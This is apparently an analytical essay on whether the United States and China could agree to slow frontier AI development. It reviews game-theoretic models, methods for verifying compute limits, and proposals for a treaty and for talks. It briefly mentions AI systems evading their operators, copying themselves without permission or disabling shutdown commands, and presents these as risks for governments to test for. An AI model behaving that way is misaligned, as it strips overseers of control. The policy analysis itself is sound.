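Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, developed a fuller version in which two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on how the states value catastrophe and victory, both race, both pause, each pauses only if it trusts the other to, or the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps going. Pausing is easier when the winner would gain less power over the loser, and hardest when the two states are nearly level.

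They think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing because experts and the public are more worried. That evidence is indirect, because the game depends on what Trump and Xi believe about the danger, which a survey of machine learning researchers cannot measure.

### What the game leaves out

Companies build the frontier models, so a president who chose restraint would still need a way to bind them. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has not agreed what a slower pace would mean. It could mean a limit on what models can do or on the computing power used to build new ones. They add that if one major developer refused to join, the risk would be almost as high as before.

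*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed speed. Once the stronger firm's models get ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, holding back is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, either can happen, as in the stag hunt. The firms in the model care only about profit, and they would hold back sooner if they also counted the harm to everybody else.

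In the form of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study, though, only the leader holds back. It stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits, while the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, American laboratories would wait while Chinese ones closed the gap, which is the outcome that American officials most want to avoid.

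Being behind may also make a player more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the unsafe choice earns more in every round. Two players who both choose it earn more per round than two who play safe, but each adds to a risk of losing everything at the end. Always playing safe brings an expected total of 59, while always playing unsafe brings 68 multiplied by the chance of surviving. Unsafe play is therefore the worse plan once the accumulated risk passes about 13 percent, but a player who looks only at the next round would not notice this.

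The two tables also ignore that governments deal with each other repeatedly. Repetition encourages restraint because a state that cheats this year can expect its rival to race next year, and Fudenberg and Koh found that this threat can support holding back now. But a leader who believes that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world permanently has no reason to fear retaliation afterwards.

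Rivals also have to detect cheating before they can punish it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheat can build a longer lead before its rival notices. So the odds of an agreement depend a good deal on what each side can see of the other's capabilities.

### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and very few factories can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory they need. A group of states that controlled those sites could track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

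Older chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to small firms that investigators could identify with more work. Using Epoch AI's figures, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for after that work.

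Large data centres can be identified in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or water-cooled plants that look unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use rooftop chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records can't single out the smallest sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip container.

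How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include bans on training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. By a rough estimate, a hundred H100 chips running at half their top speed would reach 10²⁴ in about eight months, so a hidden container of them could break the strictest limit but would need centuries to break the loosest. A state that wanted to cheat on a high limit would have to hide a much larger cluster.

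*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret facilities, partly because several small sites can now train one model together. Foreign inspectors could start by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none are removed. This would require no new technology, but each government would have to admit the other's inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that institutions like those that inspect nuclear sites took decades to build.

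### What is hard to see

An inspector who knows only where a chip is cannot tell whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a register of its work and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a secret training run. Inspectors would check the register by rerunning samples of the declared work. They would need a computer that both governments trusted to rerun the work without leaking the company's code, and nobody has built one.

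*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance that could back one another up. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and spying. These could start soon, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the equipment-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

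Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current on a single chip's power line while the chip did permitted work. A program that had learned only from those recordings then detected nearly all the hidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. The method failed when training was running during the original recording, because the program then accepted it as normal. A host that supplies a dishonest sample can therefore fool an inspector from the first day. The experiment also covered only one chip and a small model, far below the scale of a hall with 100,000 chips.

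Monitoring equipment also raises a problem of trust, because a country could use a device it designed to spy on the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. For some sites, Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure, a physical limit on how much data can leave a small group of chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which needs little traffic, but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run.

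Better algorithms are harder to police than any of this, because a researcher can carry the idea to another laboratory in their head. On past trends, they cut the computing needed to reach the same ability by a factor of about three each year, so a limit on computing that was safe when governments signed it would gradually become unsafe.

Outsiders also can't see most internal use of models. A company could keep within a training limit and still use a strong unreleased model to write code for its successor, without customers noticing. One approach that Scher and Thiergart find promising is to stop the model's files from leaving a data centre and watch that building closely. This would bring inspectors close to a company's most valuable secrets.

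| What a limit might cover | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Factory records, visits, sales records | Roughly a million older chips may have no known owner |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity records | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Training on declared chips | Registers, sensors, reruns of declared work | Mostly untested against a state that cheats |
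| New algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Ideas leave little physical trace |
| Internal use of models | Locked model files, close monitoring | Inspectors need access to company secrets |

An agreement to limit big training runs therefore looks verifiable in principle, but a ban on all AI progress does not. Even limits on training runs would need inspections that neither Washington nor Beijing has offered, and Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how each government would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

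### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that the two governments should not wait for an agreement of this kind. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own models safer whatever the other did, because an accident would hurt it. Officials would also meet to compare methods, and might discuss how to test whether a model can evade its operators or help design a pathogen. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the plan would not depend on them.

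The best argument for this approach is that it works without trust. The Americans need not believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk very seriously, but Sheehan thinks a dialogue often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. Each side would then have less reason to assume that its rival was ignoring safety altogether. The two sides also have something to discuss. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), the number of frontier safety papers published each month by Chinese researchers grew by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

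Sharing safety methods can also help a rival build stronger models, because a test for a dangerous ability partly shows how to create it. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure either effect that precisely, and American officials who already accuse Chinese companies of copying would probably argue over every case.

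The more serious doubt is whether the parallel approach would be enough, since it does nothing to slow AI development. Sheehan acknowledges that it might not be, depending on where the technology goes. In the two-player game, it might weaken the motive for limiting AI, because safer racing means a smaller shared loss, so each side would need more trust in the other before agreeing to a limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps to the pace of safety gives up less. Which effect is larger depends on whether governments treat better safety methods as permission to speed up.

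Several proposals add modest joint work to Sheehan's exchanges. Wong's *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) suggests a shared list of warning signs and joint tracking of malicious non-state groups. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls on officials to put a slowdown on the agenda.

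### A treaty to stop work on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing AI.

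The treaty would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues argue that without a ban, improving algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

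Their case rests on the size of the possible loss. They argue that no other industry would be allowed to proceed with even a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also argued in Persuasion for acting soon. He wrote that states could enforce a ban today because the chip industry is concentrated and data centres are huge, but that smaller and better chips may make enforcement impossible within years. He claimed that satellites can easily track data centres, which is true of the largest ones but not of the small sites that would matter most under MIRI's limits.

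Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up benefits from better AI and the American lead, risk leaks through inspections, and give governments tools they could use to oppress people. They reply that a private company or a state that controlled a superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom. They may be right, but the comparison assumes that superintelligence is near and that someone could control it, while their main argument for the treaty is that nobody could control it.

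*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, cites past treaties to argue against any binding deal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by weight. By the time Japan left the system in 1934 and began building freely, the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly built a vast programme to make them. The institute sees no measure for AI equivalent to a ship's tonnage, because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do.

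Chips are more like warship tonnage, which can be counted, than that argument implies. The Biological Weapons Convention failed without inspectors, which is a reason to include them in an AI agreement. The naval example is harder to answer, because a party that complies can still fall behind when another withdraws, even if compliance is easy to verify.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such an agreement might end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in the survey specifies when its restrictions will have achieved their purpose. Finke proposes a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. States could withdraw in an emergency with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have needed to put up a large data centre, so the other states would have a little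 time to respond. A short notice period makes it easier for a suspicious government to sign, but also to leave.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is close to signing an agreement to limit AI. Trump has ruled out slowing development, and in September Beijing denounced American calls for a slowdown. Leicht and Singer think China reacted more out of fear of containment than from a settled view, and that its position might change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. MIRI's draft includes a staged version whose first steps, starting with transparency measures, would look a lot like Sheehan's.

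### Talks as help for the side that is behind

Chris McGuire, who led American AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council, doubts that Beijing wants safety talks for the sake of safety. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that China sees them as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. The main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, told WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side had sought an advantage.

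McGuire supports a narrow dialogue with China that excludes chips, together with "maximum pressure" to widen the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that a China that far behind would fear American AI enough to welcome limits on it, and would keep its promises because it would expect to get caught if it broke them.

This argument is partly persuasive. A government that believes it can catch up has little reason to accept a ceiling, and Roussel and colleagues also found that racing is most likely between near equals. However, McGuire explains why China would want an agreement under those conditions but doesn't explain why the United States would. An American president with a two-year lead over a frightened rival would face strong pressure at home to keep it, and McGuire himself says that China would have little leverage. Pressure on China also gives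 Beijing reason to believe that the winner of the race will use its power against the loser, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger prize for winning makes a mutual pause harder.

Talks can also help the country that leads in AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weak points. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property (*Can the US and China really talk AI?*). A meeting about reporting accidents would give little opportunity for theft, unlike a joint laboratory.

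China has also changed since Geneva. Center now sees more Chinese researchers taking the risks seriously and Chinese leaders speaking about them more openly. He thinks China's stronger models have given Beijing confidence, which could make it more willing to accept rules or less willing to slow down. In September, he worried that China might let the Americans argue about safety while it sold its models around the world.

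The Trump administration has since followed something close to McGuire's advice by opening a dialogue and then tightening the chip rules. Both governments still say they have agreed on the incident channel, but China has not accepted any limit on its models. McGuire would expect that at this stage, but so would people who think pressure makes limits impossible.

### Trading safety for chips

McGuire writes that Chinese leaders and companies have repeatedly named American export controls as the biggest constraint on the country's AI. Washington could therefore offer to sell more chips if Beijing accepts limits on what it does with them. In the first version of the game, racing beats restraint by one point, so a reward worth more than one point, given only if China shows restraint, would change its choice.

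Chips are a poor reward because they raise China's ability to race later, so each delivery would increase the temptation it was meant to offset. Sheehan objects for a different reason. He argues that making AI safe takes years of sustained effort, and that a government that does it as a grudging concession will do it badly. If chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss, he would walk away. The Korea Times column also calls for keeping the talks separate from the economic contest. The question may be theoretical for now, since an analyst told ABC News in September that looser controls were probably not open to negotiation (*China and the US are competing for AI dominance*, 2026).

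Washington could use a threat instead of a reward. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington prepare to throttle Chinese AI, then offer to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. This is more honest than asking China to accept tighter controls first and hope for a deal later, which is how Beijing read the September essay on pacing. The proposal's weakness is that Washington has already tightened the controls several times for other reasons, so Chinese negotiators would want to know which ones it would actually lift as part of a deal.

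Baker and colleagues suggest a third kind of exchange, access to chips in return for inspection. If American officials could check how a customer used its chips, they might replace some bans on whole countries with rules about particular uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds that checks built to enforce export controls could later be used to monitor an international agreement. Enforcing the controls would give engineers practice, but it would be hard to persuade China that a device first used for American enforcement was neutral.

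### What security language does to the odds

AI reached the presidents' agenda partly because officials came to see it as a security threat. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but that they had shown little interest. Their attitude changed in the weeks after Mythos appeared, since a president pays more attention to a danger that might shut down banks than to a paper on alignment.

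Security officials also share some fears. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told ABC News that there was room for cooperation on cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of human control. He said Chinese policy documents list finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport among the sectors at risk. The United States would list the same sectors.

But security thinking also changes what a government counts as a gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a state that values its own capability minus some share of its rival's. In the game with the shared accident loss, if each government counts every point its rival gains as half a point lost, a loss of 2 is no longer enough to make restraint stable. The expected loss to each country would have to exceed 5 points before either would keep to a limit that the other was keeping. If each government cares only about the difference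 between them, no shared loss is large enough, because it lowers both totals equally and leaves the difference unchanged.

Security language therefore probably makes rivals more likely to reach agreements about attackers and accidents, where neither government gains from the other's misfortune, but less likely to agree on limits to how capable models become. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Beijing adopted it too, both governments would be reasoning in this way.

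Secrecy is another obstacle to verification. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see superintelligence as a strategic prize. Inspectors would find those facilities harder to check than any company's data centre, and a defence ministry that held the strongest models would be the least likely to admit a foreign engineer with a power sensor.

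Washington also justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, observes that the United States wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. It also criticises Beijing for never publishing a clear agenda for the talks. The Korea Times reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. This suspicion will be hard to remove while the same American officials run both the chip controls and the safety talks.

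Chinese officials attach demands that democracies could not accept. Content control is a large part of China's binding AI rules, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Beijing could read a joint promise to prevent "harmful" AI as committing an American president to restrain a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. No Congress would want to pass a law requiring that, and American courts would strike it down. Negotiators can avoid the problem by naming specific behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission or disabling a shutdown command, and leaving out terms like "stability" and "harmful information". China's own technical committee has already listed most such behaviours.
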